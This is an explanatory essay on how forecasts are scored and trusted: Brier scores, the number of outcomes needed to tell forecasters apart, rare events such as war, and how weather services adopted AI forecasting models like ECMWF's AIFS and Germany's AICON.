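# Feedback frequency, verifiable outcomes and institutional trust in forecasts

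## What is a track record, and what has it to do with trust?

A forecast is a statement, usually with a probability, about an event or quantity not yet known. Airports act every day on machine forecasts of storms, and supermarkets on machine forecasts of demand for stock, but foreign ministries seldom act on machine forecasts of wars, alliances or the long-run effects of a policy. A natural explanation is that machine forecasters have a track record for weather but not for war. A *track record* is a forecaster's past forecasts, all recorded in advance and scored against outcomes. If this explanation is right, governments might have no good way to tell if an AI system one day gives better strategic advice (recommendations of one course of action over others) than any human.

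Suppose an official receives two forecasts: a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 10% chance of war between two neighbouring states within ten years. The rain forecaster, who covers a single city, will collect 365 outcomes in a year, while the war forecaster will collect one in a decade. They differ in *feedback frequency*, the number of scorable outcomes that arrive in a given time. Their forecasts also differ in *resolution delay*, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. The delay is one day for rain and up to ten years for war, because a war would resolve the forecast as soon as it began, but peace can be confirmed only at the end of the decade.

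The two events also differ in *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind occur. Many cities get rain on about one day in three, while a 10% risk of war over ten years, spread evenly, comes to about 1% a year. Another difference is *outcome verifiability*, which is how far informed people who disagree would accept the same verdict on what happened. Rain is measured with a gauge, and by convention a day with more than 0.2 mm counts as wet. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists under the World Meteorological Organization that maintains a guide to scoring forecasts, acknowledges that gauges have errors too, but forecasters can ignore errors much smaller than their own. With war, there may be a naval blockade, or a month of shelling that neither government calls a war, and the official's colleagues may argue for years over whether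 the forecast came true.

Rarity, slow resolution and disputable outcomes tend to go together in practice, which makes it hard to tell which of them undermines trust in forecasts. But they can occur separately. A total eclipse over a given city is rare, and a forecast of one may take a century to resolve, yet nobody will dispute whether it happened. An analyst who records every evening whether peace talks made progress gets outcomes quickly and often, but her critics can dispute them. A bank sees thousands of loans end each year, but each loan takes years and few default.

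### Scoring five forecasts by hand

The most common measure of accuracy for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. If p is the stated probability, x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, and there are n forecasts, then

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The table gives five invented rain forecasts, along with the gaps for a rival forecaster who says 40% every day because it rained on two of the five days.

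| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Forecaster's squared gap | Rival's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | rain (1) | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Tuesday | 0.7 | rain (1) | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Wednesday | 0.6 | dry (0) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Thursday | 0.3 | dry (0) | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Friday | 0.2 | dry (0) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Mean | | | 0.118 | 0.24 |

The forecaster's score of 0.118 means little without a comparison. *Skill* is accuracy beyond that of a simple rival method, such as always forecasting the base rate. Here that method scores 0.24, so the usual skill score is 1 − 0.118/0.24, or about 0.51. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the rival method, and a negative score is worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecaster, because the 40% base rate could be known only after the week ended.

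Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, did the same calculation with real forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten forecasts of rain at 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant forecast of the base rate. (He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs to 2 and both figures are double what the modern formula gives.) His main worry was that forecasters were shading their forecasts to suit whatever scoring scheme their employer used. His score removes the incentive to do this. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is b but states p. Her expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b). She cannot change b(1 − b), so she gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score only by stating what she believes.

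A good Brier score requires two abilities, and a forecaster can have one without the other. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It should rain on about 70% of the days when she says 70%. *Discrimination*, often called "resolution" in the forecasting literature, is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The forecaster in the table gave wet days 80% on average and dry days about 37%, so she shows some discrimination, but five forecasts at five different probabilities are too few to judge her calibration. The lazy rival has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Brier also tabulated a series of 85 forecasts with the opposite fault. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their probabilities were much too high. It rained 7% of the time when they gave rain a chance below 20%, and half the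 time when they gave it 80% or more.

Raw Brier scores are misleading when events are rare. A forecaster who gives every pair of neighbours a 1% chance of war each year, and has the base rate right, will average about 0.01. That looks much better than the rain forecaster's 0.118 but requires no skill. The skill score corrects for this, but the Joint Working Group warns that it is unstable in small sets of forecasts and that rarer events need larger sets (the next section discusses how large). The score for a single forecast is even less informative. The official's 10% forecast of war will score 0.01 if peace holds and 0.81 if it does not, while a competitor's 1% forecast will score 0.0001 or 0.98. If peace holds, the competitor gets the better score even if 10% was exactly right.

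### Reliance, trust and deserved trust

Suppose the official moves tomorrow's ceremony indoors because of the rain forecast. This is *reliance*, which means letting a forecast change what an institution does, whatever its staff believe about the forecast. She can rely on the forecast without trusting the forecaster. She may have phoned two other services first, or had no other information.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers think of trust as reliance plus something further, but they disagree about what. One influential answer is goodwill in the trusted party, which explains why a friend can betray you but an alarm clock can only disappoint you. On that view, trusting a forecasting model is a sort of mistake. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* offers a broader account that includes objects, such as the ropes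 climbers say they trust. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. A runner on muddy ground has to rely on the ground but doesn't trust it, because she tests every step.

*Institutional trust* is an organisation's settled willingness to rely on a source without rechecking each forecast. An organisation can trust a source and still score its forecasts. Nguyen describes trust as a general disposition not to question, which someone can interrupt now and then without losing. A weather service that grades its model every winter can therefore still trust it for the rest of the year. But an agency that has an analyst redo every forecast before anyone acts is relying on the analyst rather than the original source.

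The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the party being trusted. Trust can therefore be justified (based on good evidence) without being well-grounded (placed in something trustworthy). For example, an official who trusts a bad forecaster after a long run of lucky forecasts has justified trust that is not well-grounded. People can also fail to trust a source that deserves it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call inappropriate reliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of capable automation "disuse". A government that ignored an excellent forecaster of wars would be a case of disuse, and without a track record it would probably never learn of its mistake.

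### How a person acquires skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, spent much of his studying fire commanders and nurses whose intuitions were very good. They set out to write about their differences and found few. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could notice and what happens afterwards. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

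Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, using signs some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers do not meet the regularity condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker counts as highly regular because good play reliably improves the odds, even though good players lose hands.

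Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting close to a "zero-validity" environment, one where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of expert political judgment, published in 2005, in which highly educated specialists did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They add that the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways no one could have predicted, if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But Tetlock's study cannot show whether the specialists failed because there were no cues to find or because they had too little feedback to learn them. Kahneman and Klein themselves describe the feedback on long-term judgments as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Later work also found people who do beat chance at political forecasting, mostly on questions that close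 within a year or so. In The Brains Blog's *Expertise*, the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson treats these forecasters as a puzzle for theories on which expertise comes from practice with good feedback.

An expert's confidence is of little help in judging whether to trust a forecast. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would turn out. The feeling persisted even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

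Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, sorted environments by the quality of their feedback. In a *kind* learning environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it links outcomes to the judgments they bear on. In a *wicked* one, it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells Hogarth's original example of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right, because he carried the infection from one tongue to the next on his unwashed hands. His case shows that even a flawless track record can mislead when the forecaster can affect the outcome.

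Hogarth and colleagues refine the idea by distinguishing the setting where someone learns from the setting where she applies what she learned. They call an environment kind when the two match, apart from random noise. A personnel manager who hires only people with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed, so she learns from a filtered sample, and more years of experience may not improve her judgment.

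Kindness and regularity are different properties of an environment, and people who use the terms do not always agree on which environments have them. Watson lists firefighting among the wicked environments, while Kahneman and Klein think it is fairly regular and good for developing intuition.

### Whether anyone else can tell

The discussion so far concerns how a person gets good at something. Whether other people can recognise her skill is a separate question, which is easy to miss because for humans the two usually go together. A weather forecaster learns from thousands of outcomes, and her employer can score her on those same outcomes. Without them, she could neither develop her skill nor prove it.

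Machines weaken the connection between skill and a track record. Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms can outdo people where cues are weak, because statistical analysis is better at finding such cues and a program applies them consistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical judgments were clearly better than those of clinicians in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. A program could in principle learn from centuries of diplomatic archives, or from data on something else entirely, and become skilled at forecasting wars over ten years without having been in use for decades. But officials deciding whether to rely on it would still need to see some outcomes, which would take as long as ever to arrive.

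Such skill is possible, but that does not mean any machine has it. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building a good algorithm include a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Wars are a poor source of all three. Hogarth and colleagues wrote about people, but we can also ask their question of a program, which is whether the past it learned from resembles the future it must forecast. Success at forecasting archived events would not answer that question.

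Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, advise against judging a source by how expert it seems. They define expertise as superior performance that the expert can reproduce, and they note that an astrologer can reason consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour with no link to what people then do. People's claims to expertise correlate only modestly with their results.

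In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can, without becoming an expert, reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

Arguments are hard to use because most of the premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. She can still watch who answers whose objections, though a polished debater may look better informed than he is. Agreement among experts has a subtler weakness. Suppose expert X believes some hypothesis H, and then Y turns out to believe it as well. Y's agreement should move the novice only by the ratio

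P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. A guru and a thousand disciples who believe whatever the guru says therefore count as one opinion. Two forecasting models trained on much the same text might count as little more than one, even if different companies sell them. Credentials are an indirect form of agreement, since the people who award them certify that a trainee has mastered what they themselves believe. Evidence of bias is often the easiest kind to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But evidence that one expert has a motive to mislead does not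 show that a rival expert is competent.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence about an expert. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's past claims even if she could not judge them when they were made, because a statement is esoteric, or beyond her ability to judge, only from a given position, and positions change with time. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could say whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to, and the statement will have become *exoteric*. A novice who repeatedly sees someone's statements of this kind come true can infer that this person has some way of knowing that she lacks, even if she has no idea what it is. The same inference applies to machines whose workings nobody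 understands.

Repairs can build a track record too. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioners can watch a technician work on a broken one and see that it runs again sooner than broken ones left alone. Comparing what happens with and without an intervention is easy for air conditioners and very hard for foreign policy, which is one reason advice is harder to check than a forecast. Trust can also spread from a few people with proven records to those they train or vouch for.

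Goldman acknowledges that novices rarely have access to these records. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Available records may also be incomplete. Hogarth and colleagues mention mutual fund companies that drop their worst funds, which makes the average past return of the remaining funds look better than what investors actually got. The definition of a track record therefore has to include *all* of a forecaster's past forecasts.

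The official's two forecasts are also harder to check than the astronomer's because they are probabilities. The astronomer says the eclipse will happen, and one look at the sky shows whether it did. Tomorrow's weather alone won't show whether a 70% chance of rain was right. To test that number, the official can wait for another hundred days on which the rain forecaster says 70% and count the wet ones. But with the war forecast, even if the peace holds for the whole ten years, the official still won't know whether 1% or 30% would have been the better number.

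## How many outcomes does it take to show that a forecaster is good?

Even a hundred days on which the rain forecaster says 70% are too few for the official to reliably tell whether the real chance is 70% or 60%. If it is 70%, between 61 and 79 of those days will be wet about 95% of the time. If it is only 60%, the count will still fall in that range nearly half the time.

The official usually needs to know which of two sources to use, perhaps a new model or her own analysts, and seldom whether a number is exactly right. Comparing the two is easier if both have forecast the same events, because some of the luck affects both and cancels out.

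### Comparing Brier scores

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% every day, and forecaster A always says 70% while forecaster B always says 60%. On a wet day A's squared gap is 0.09 and B's is 0.16, so A gains 0.07 on B. On a dry day the gaps are 0.49 and 0.36, so A loses 0.13. A's average lead is δ = 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. The daily lead differs by 0.20 between wet and dry days, so its variance is σ² = 0.20² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0084. Its standard deviation is σ = √0.0084 ≈ 0.092, about nine times the average lead, so the result on any one day depends far more on luck than on skill.

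Averaging over n days shrinks the standard deviation to σ/√n. The official wants to avoid being fooled by luck, so she will declare A better only if his lead is larger than equally good forecasters would produce 5% of the time. That puts the threshold at z_α = 1.645 standard deviations. She also wants an 80% chance of noticing if A really is better (statisticians call this chance the *power* of the test), so δ must lie another z_β = 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold. Hence δ = (z_α + z_β)σ/√n, which rearranges to

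n = (z_α + z_β)² σ² / δ²

With these numbers, n is 6.18 × 0.0084 / 0.0001, or about 520. Collecting that many outcomes would take 17 months if they came daily and 520 years if they came yearly.

If A forecasts the true chance p and B is off by d, then δ = d² and σ² = 4p(1 − p)d², so n is proportional to 1/d². Halving d quadruples the number of outcomes needed to tell the two forecasters apart.

Forecasting tournaments often have only about a hundred questions. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, tested a perfect forecaster against noisier ones. With 100 unrelated questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the perfect forecaster came out significantly ahead less than half the time.

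*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for a tournament of that size. If two people's forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, a lead of less than 0.02 in average Brier score could easily be luck. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, won his department's tournament for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. He concludes that he probably got lucky.

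### Comparing likelihoods

The official could instead ask how much each outcome should shift her odds that A's probabilities are right rather than B's. A gave rain 70% and B gave it 60%, so a wet day multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. A dry day multiplies them by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. These multipliers are *likelihood ratios*. Their logarithms add up from day to day, which makes them easy to average:

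0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216

The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If the official starts with even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1, she needs ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which takes 139 forecasts on average. That is under five months of daily outcomes, or 139 years of yearly ones. If she starts out thinking that A is 20 times less likely to be right than B, she needs twice as many forecasts.

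MacKay explains that if a gambler knows the true chances and bets optimally against a bookmaker, the logarithm of her money grows at exactly this average rate. If B were the bookmaker and took no commission, A would typically need about 139 bets to turn £1 into £20.

The likelihood ratio takes 139 outcomes here, compared with 520 for Brier scores, mainly because it compares only two possibilities, a 70% chance of rain and a 60% chance. The Brier test has to rule out that A and B are equally good, which in this case would mean a true chance of 65%, halfway between their forecasts. Distinguishing 70% from 65% takes roughly four times as many outcomes as distinguishing 70% from 60%. An ordinary 5% test of 70% against 60%, again with 80% power, would need only about 140.

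The 139 also gives less assurance, because it is the number of outcomes at which the odds reach 20 to 1 on average (on the logarithmic scale). About half the time, A will not have reached 20 to 1 by then. To have an 80% chance of reaching it, the official should plan for about 270 outcomes.

Judging forecasters takes even more outcomes when the events are rare. Suppose that the true chance of war between two neighbours is 1% a year, and that one forecaster says 1% while another says 2%, and so expects twice as many wars. Each peaceful year raises the odds that the first forecaster is right by only about 1%, because both thought peace very likely, and a single war would halve those odds. The log odds rise by an average of 0.0031 nats a year, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 960 years. The Brier test would take about 2,450 years.

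### Choosing among many forecasters

An institution buying forecasts often has dozens of candidates, and the obvious approach is to pick the one with the best score. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) tests this by simulating tournaments of 100 questions. The approach works tolerably with two contestants, where a forecaster whose probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points beats one who is off by 15 about three times in four.

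Aldous then entered 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. They made nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' forecasts varied more, and a few happened to err in the direction that events went. When even the best contestants made sizeable errors, winners came from nearer the top, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous assumed that contestants' errors were independent, which he admits is unrealistic, since people working from the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

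The official can protect herself by demanding stronger evidence. If she tests 300 candidates against her current source, a crude but standard correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 300. She would then need about 1,650 outcomes instead of 520 to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage like A's.

### Questions about the same war

All these counts assume that each outcome is independent of the others. Suppose a war breaks out and the official asks both forecasters 100 questions about it, such as whether the capital will fall by June, whether a port will reopen and whether a million people will flee. If the invading army collapses, dozens of the answers change together.

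If n outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For independent outcomes it would be σ²/n. The *effective sample size*, meaning the number of independent outcomes that would be equally informative, is therefore

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 100 questions about one war and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of outcomes is 100/30.7, or about 3.26. Asking 1,000 questions would barely raise it, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.33. At 3.26 effective outcomes per war, the 520 outcomes of the Brier test would require about 160 wars.

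Strictly, the relevant correlation is between the differences in the two forecasters' scores on each outcome. If A is more pessimistic than B about everything in the war, these differences are as correlated as the outcomes. If A is more pessimistic about the port but more optimistic about the capital, some of the correlation cancels. Rainy days also come in runs, but this is much less of a problem because each morning both forecasters know what happened the day before and can adjust.

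Correlated questions also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who is asked in 2023 about US politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. She could pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate were sure to take office. Half the time she would do terribly, and half the time she would do so well that she would probably beat every well-calibrated rival. Correlation also makes election forecasts hard to assess. Each presidential election produces fifty state results, but they are not fifty independent tests, because polls tend to miss in the same direction in many states at once. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

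### When nothing has happened yet

For some of the events governments care about most, the count so far is zero. No one has fought a nuclear war in the 81 years since August 1945. How much can we infer from that about the annual risk?

If the risk of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials with no events, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. After 81 years without a nuclear war, that limit is 3.7% a year. At that rate, a nuclear war within the next century would be about 98% likely. The record is also compatible with a risk close to zero.

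The year of the Cuban missile crisis, 1962, was surely more dangerous than most. The rule limits only the average risk over the period, and next year's risk could be higher.

Suppose one forecaster has said 1% a year since 1945 and another has said 0.1%. The chance of 81 quiet years is 44% if the first forecaster is right and 92% if the second is. The record of the nuclear age so far therefore favours the second forecaster by about 2 to 1, and it would take roughly 330 quiet years in total to reach 20 to 1.

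Engineers met this problem in software. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure.

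Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program run perfectly for t₀ hours. If she began with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After a thousand perfect hours, she therefore has even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion hours would require watching for a billion hours, or 114,000 years on one machine. She can shorten the test only by starting with a favourable opinion, and her conclusion then depends almost entirely on that opinion. To finish with a median of a million hours after testing for a thousand, she must essentially believe in the million before the test begins.

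They apply similar reasoning to a development method that has succeeded every time so far. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a strategic adviser who has been right about all five major crises of a career, that is 6/7, or about 86%. The adviser is worth listening to, but the advice still needs checking because the chance of an error next time is 1 in 7.

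In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their argument and stand by it, but correct a common misreading. They never proposed one numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. Cheap computing has since made enormous simulated tests possible, which shifts the doubt to whether those tests can be trusted.

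### Has war become rarer?

Large wars are so rare that two centuries of them may be too few to show whether the risk has changed. Historians call the decades since 1945 the "long peace" because the great powers have not fought each other on anything like the scale of the world wars. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, investigated whether this lull could be due to chance. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) summarises and discusses his 2018 study, which covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He counted the deadliest quarter as large, which meant wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

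There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Suppose that in 1940 one forecaster had predicted that large wars would become half as frequent, and another that nothing would change. The first would have expected about five by 2003 and the second about ten. If wars arrive at random at a steady rate, the five that occurred favour the first forecaster by between 5 and 6 to 1. That is some evidence, but even after 64 years the odds are below 20 to 1. The comparison also overstates the evidence for the first forecaster, because people proposed the long peace as a hypothesis after noticing that large wars had become rarer.

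Clauset's test allows for this. He kept the year in which each of the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, so the odds of a war being large never changed. He repeated this many times and looked for lulls anywhere in the simulated histories. In 62% of them, there was a period at least as long as the one after 1940 with as few large wars or fewer.

He then extended the simulations into the future and found that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before 95% of the unchanging worlds looked more violent. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes a range of 100 to 140 years from his original paper. Even if no large wars had followed 2003, that threshold would have been reached only a few decades sooner.

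This does not show that efforts to prevent war have failed. Clauset thinks his results rule out a dramatic change but not a modest one, and he attributes the long wait partly to the small number of large wars. But Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for shifts in the statistics of war deaths without choosing dates beforehand, and found changes around 1910 and 1950. The results may differ partly because the decades after 1950 look far more unusual compared with the world wars than with the whole record since 1823. Specialists using the same database still disagree about whether the risk changed, and an official grading a forecast of that change would have no better evidence.

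### What shortens the wait

It takes few outcomes to show a large difference in skill. The table gives the number of independent outcomes needed when the better forecaster states the true chance. The smaller figures are rough.

| Better forecaster (and truth) | Rival | Brier test, 80% power | Average wait for 20-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 14 | 8 |
| 70% | 40% | 58 | 16 |
| 70% | 60% | 520 | 139 |
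| 1% | 2% | 2,450 | 960 |

If a machine could correctly assign a 90% probability to events that the best human analysts put at 50%, about a dozen outcomes would be enough to show its advantage. A slight advantage, or one that concerns small probabilities, is harder to show.

Rare events can also be very informative if a forecaster predicts them. Suppose the rival puts the chance of war at 1% every year, while the machine puts it at 50% in the year when war breaks out. That one outcome shifts the odds by 50 to 1 in the machine's favour. Each false alarm at 50% roughly halves them, so the machine is still ahead by about 25 to 1 after one false alarm, but by less than 2 to 1 after five. However, the official has to wait for a war, and she has to have chosen the machine beforehand, because among 300 forecasters someone will probably have predicted almost any war.

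Pooling across countries helps too. With 100 pairs of neighbours, each at a 1% risk of war, the 960 years in the table would fall to less than ten if the wars were independent. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues pooled this way in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, asking the same questions about slow-moving changes in many countries. But wars spread, which makes pooling less effective. If a war between one pair raised the chance for each other pair from 1% to about 6%, the correlation would be 0.05. The 100 pairs would then count as about 17 independent pairs, and the test would take nearly sixty years.

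Pooling also assumes that the cases are alike. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a good record on earlier products supports a new product only if the new one belongs to the same population, and they know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Clauset could have enlarged his sample by adding civil wars, which are about three times as numerous as wars between states, but he left them out because they have different causes. A forecaster who has predicted a hundred border disputes well may have no special insight into a confrontation between nuclear powers.

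The remaining remedy is to ask many unrelated questions at once. An official who asks 520 one-year questions in January could tell A from B by the following January, instead of waiting 520 years. Asking more questions raises the feedback frequency but doesn't shorten the resolution delay. If the official wants to know who is better at forecasting ten years ahead, most of the answers may still be ten years away, however many questions she asks.

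## Why do institutions rely on machine forecasts in weather and logistics?

A weather service can check a new ten-day forecast after ten days, using readings from thousands of weather stations. Since the 1950s, services have computed forecasts by solving the equations of the atmosphere, and they routinely score the results. So when researchers began publishing a very different kind of model in 2022, weather services already had a way to test it. By 2025, forecasters in Europe and the United States were using such models every day.

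The new AI models learn from past weather instead of solving equations. Most of them train on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. A typical AI model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses this prediction as the new starting point and repeats the step until it reaches, for example, day ten. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the weather that followed. The years from 1979 to 2022 contain about 64,000 six-hour steps. Models get their skill from this steady supply of outcomes, which also lets weather services score them.

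### How the European centre adopted an AI model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made the reanalysis that most AI weather models train on. It then built its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS ran four times a day in a test phase before it became fully operational on 25 February 2025. ECMWF announced gains of up to 20% over leading physics-based models, but kept its own physics-based model running alongside AIFS (ECMWF, 2025).

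Good average scores did not show whether AIFS could forecast weather unlike any in its training data. In *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan take some reassurance from a snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025. AIFS forecast the storm accurately four days ahead, although snow like that falls there about once a century and the training data held no clear precedent. This is weak evidence because it is a single success that the developers picked out afterwards, but it helps address a question that scores from ordinary days cannot settle.

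They also knew that training AIFS to minimise the mean squared error made it predict small-scale extremes poorly. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 100 knots to one of two towns and 20 knots to the other, and the model cannot determine which town will get the stronger winds. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 60 knots for both towns, which will be wrong for both.

ECMWF responded with an *ensemble*, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that together give a range of possibilities. Its developers trained it on a score that extends the Brier score to quantities by adding up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible threshold, such as more than 1 mm of rain or more than 2 mm. After a period of real-time testing, the ensemble became operational on 1 July 2025. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson report improvements of up to 25%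 over the physics-based ensemble, mostly for conditions well above the ground. They also report worse forecasts of surface wind and list known faults, including forecasts of traces of rain in deserts where none fell.

Germany's weather service, the DWD, began running its own AI model, AICON, around the clock on 2 September 2025, and its forecasters spent the next six months comparing the output with other models in their daily work. *AICON* (2026) reports mixed results. The model beat its physics-based counterpart on most surface variables in the first days of a forecast, but it was worse at surface pressure beyond about day two, and at long range it produced unrealistically heavy rain at fixed points along coastlines. Its engineers also gave up the guarantee, standard in physics-based models, that running the same forecast twice gives exactly the same numbers, because keeping it would have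 taken too much computing. Because its forecasters knew where the model was weak, the DWD could still make AICON operational on 2 March 2026, and it now bases its weather warnings partly on the model's forecasts.

Institutions have to keep checking a model after they adopt it. AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather from ECMWF's physics-based system. Tests showed that a major update to that system would raise AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%, even though the AI model had not changed. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, retrained the model on examples of the new input, which removed the loss of accuracy except for a small one in the Arctic. ECMWF switched to the retrained version on 12 May 2026. In Hogarth's terms, the update created a mismatch between the setting where the model had learned and the setting where it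 had to work, and ECMWF could measure that mismatch because it had plenty of outcomes to check forecasts against.

### A test with only a few storms

Hurricane forecasts are harder to judge because there are few hurricanes. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center issued only 240 forecasts in the Atlantic, in a season with 13 named storms. But each forecast covers eight points in time, from 12 hours to five days ahead, and each point yields an error in nautical miles for the storm's position and in knots for its wind speed. A 300-mile miss counts for more than a 30-mile one, so each outcome provides more information about the forecaster than a yes or no would.

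Scoring a hurricane forecast still takes some judgment. After each season the center's staff draw up a "best track", a smoothed history of each storm's position and strength. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Forecast Verification Report* that the best track may lie 5 to 10 miles or more from the observed position of a hurricane's eye. That difference is sizeable compared with the average 12-hour forecast error, which was 20 nautical miles in 2025, but small compared with the average five-day error of 162 nautical miles.

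In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) used the center's own procedure to score four freely available AI models on tropical cyclones across the northern hemisphere from May to November 2023. They located every predicted storm with the same software. The center publishes each forecast three hours after the observations it starts from, before most models have finished running, so its staff take the previous run, usually six hours old, and shift it to match the storm's current position and strength. DeMaria and colleagues adjusted the AI forecasts the same way.

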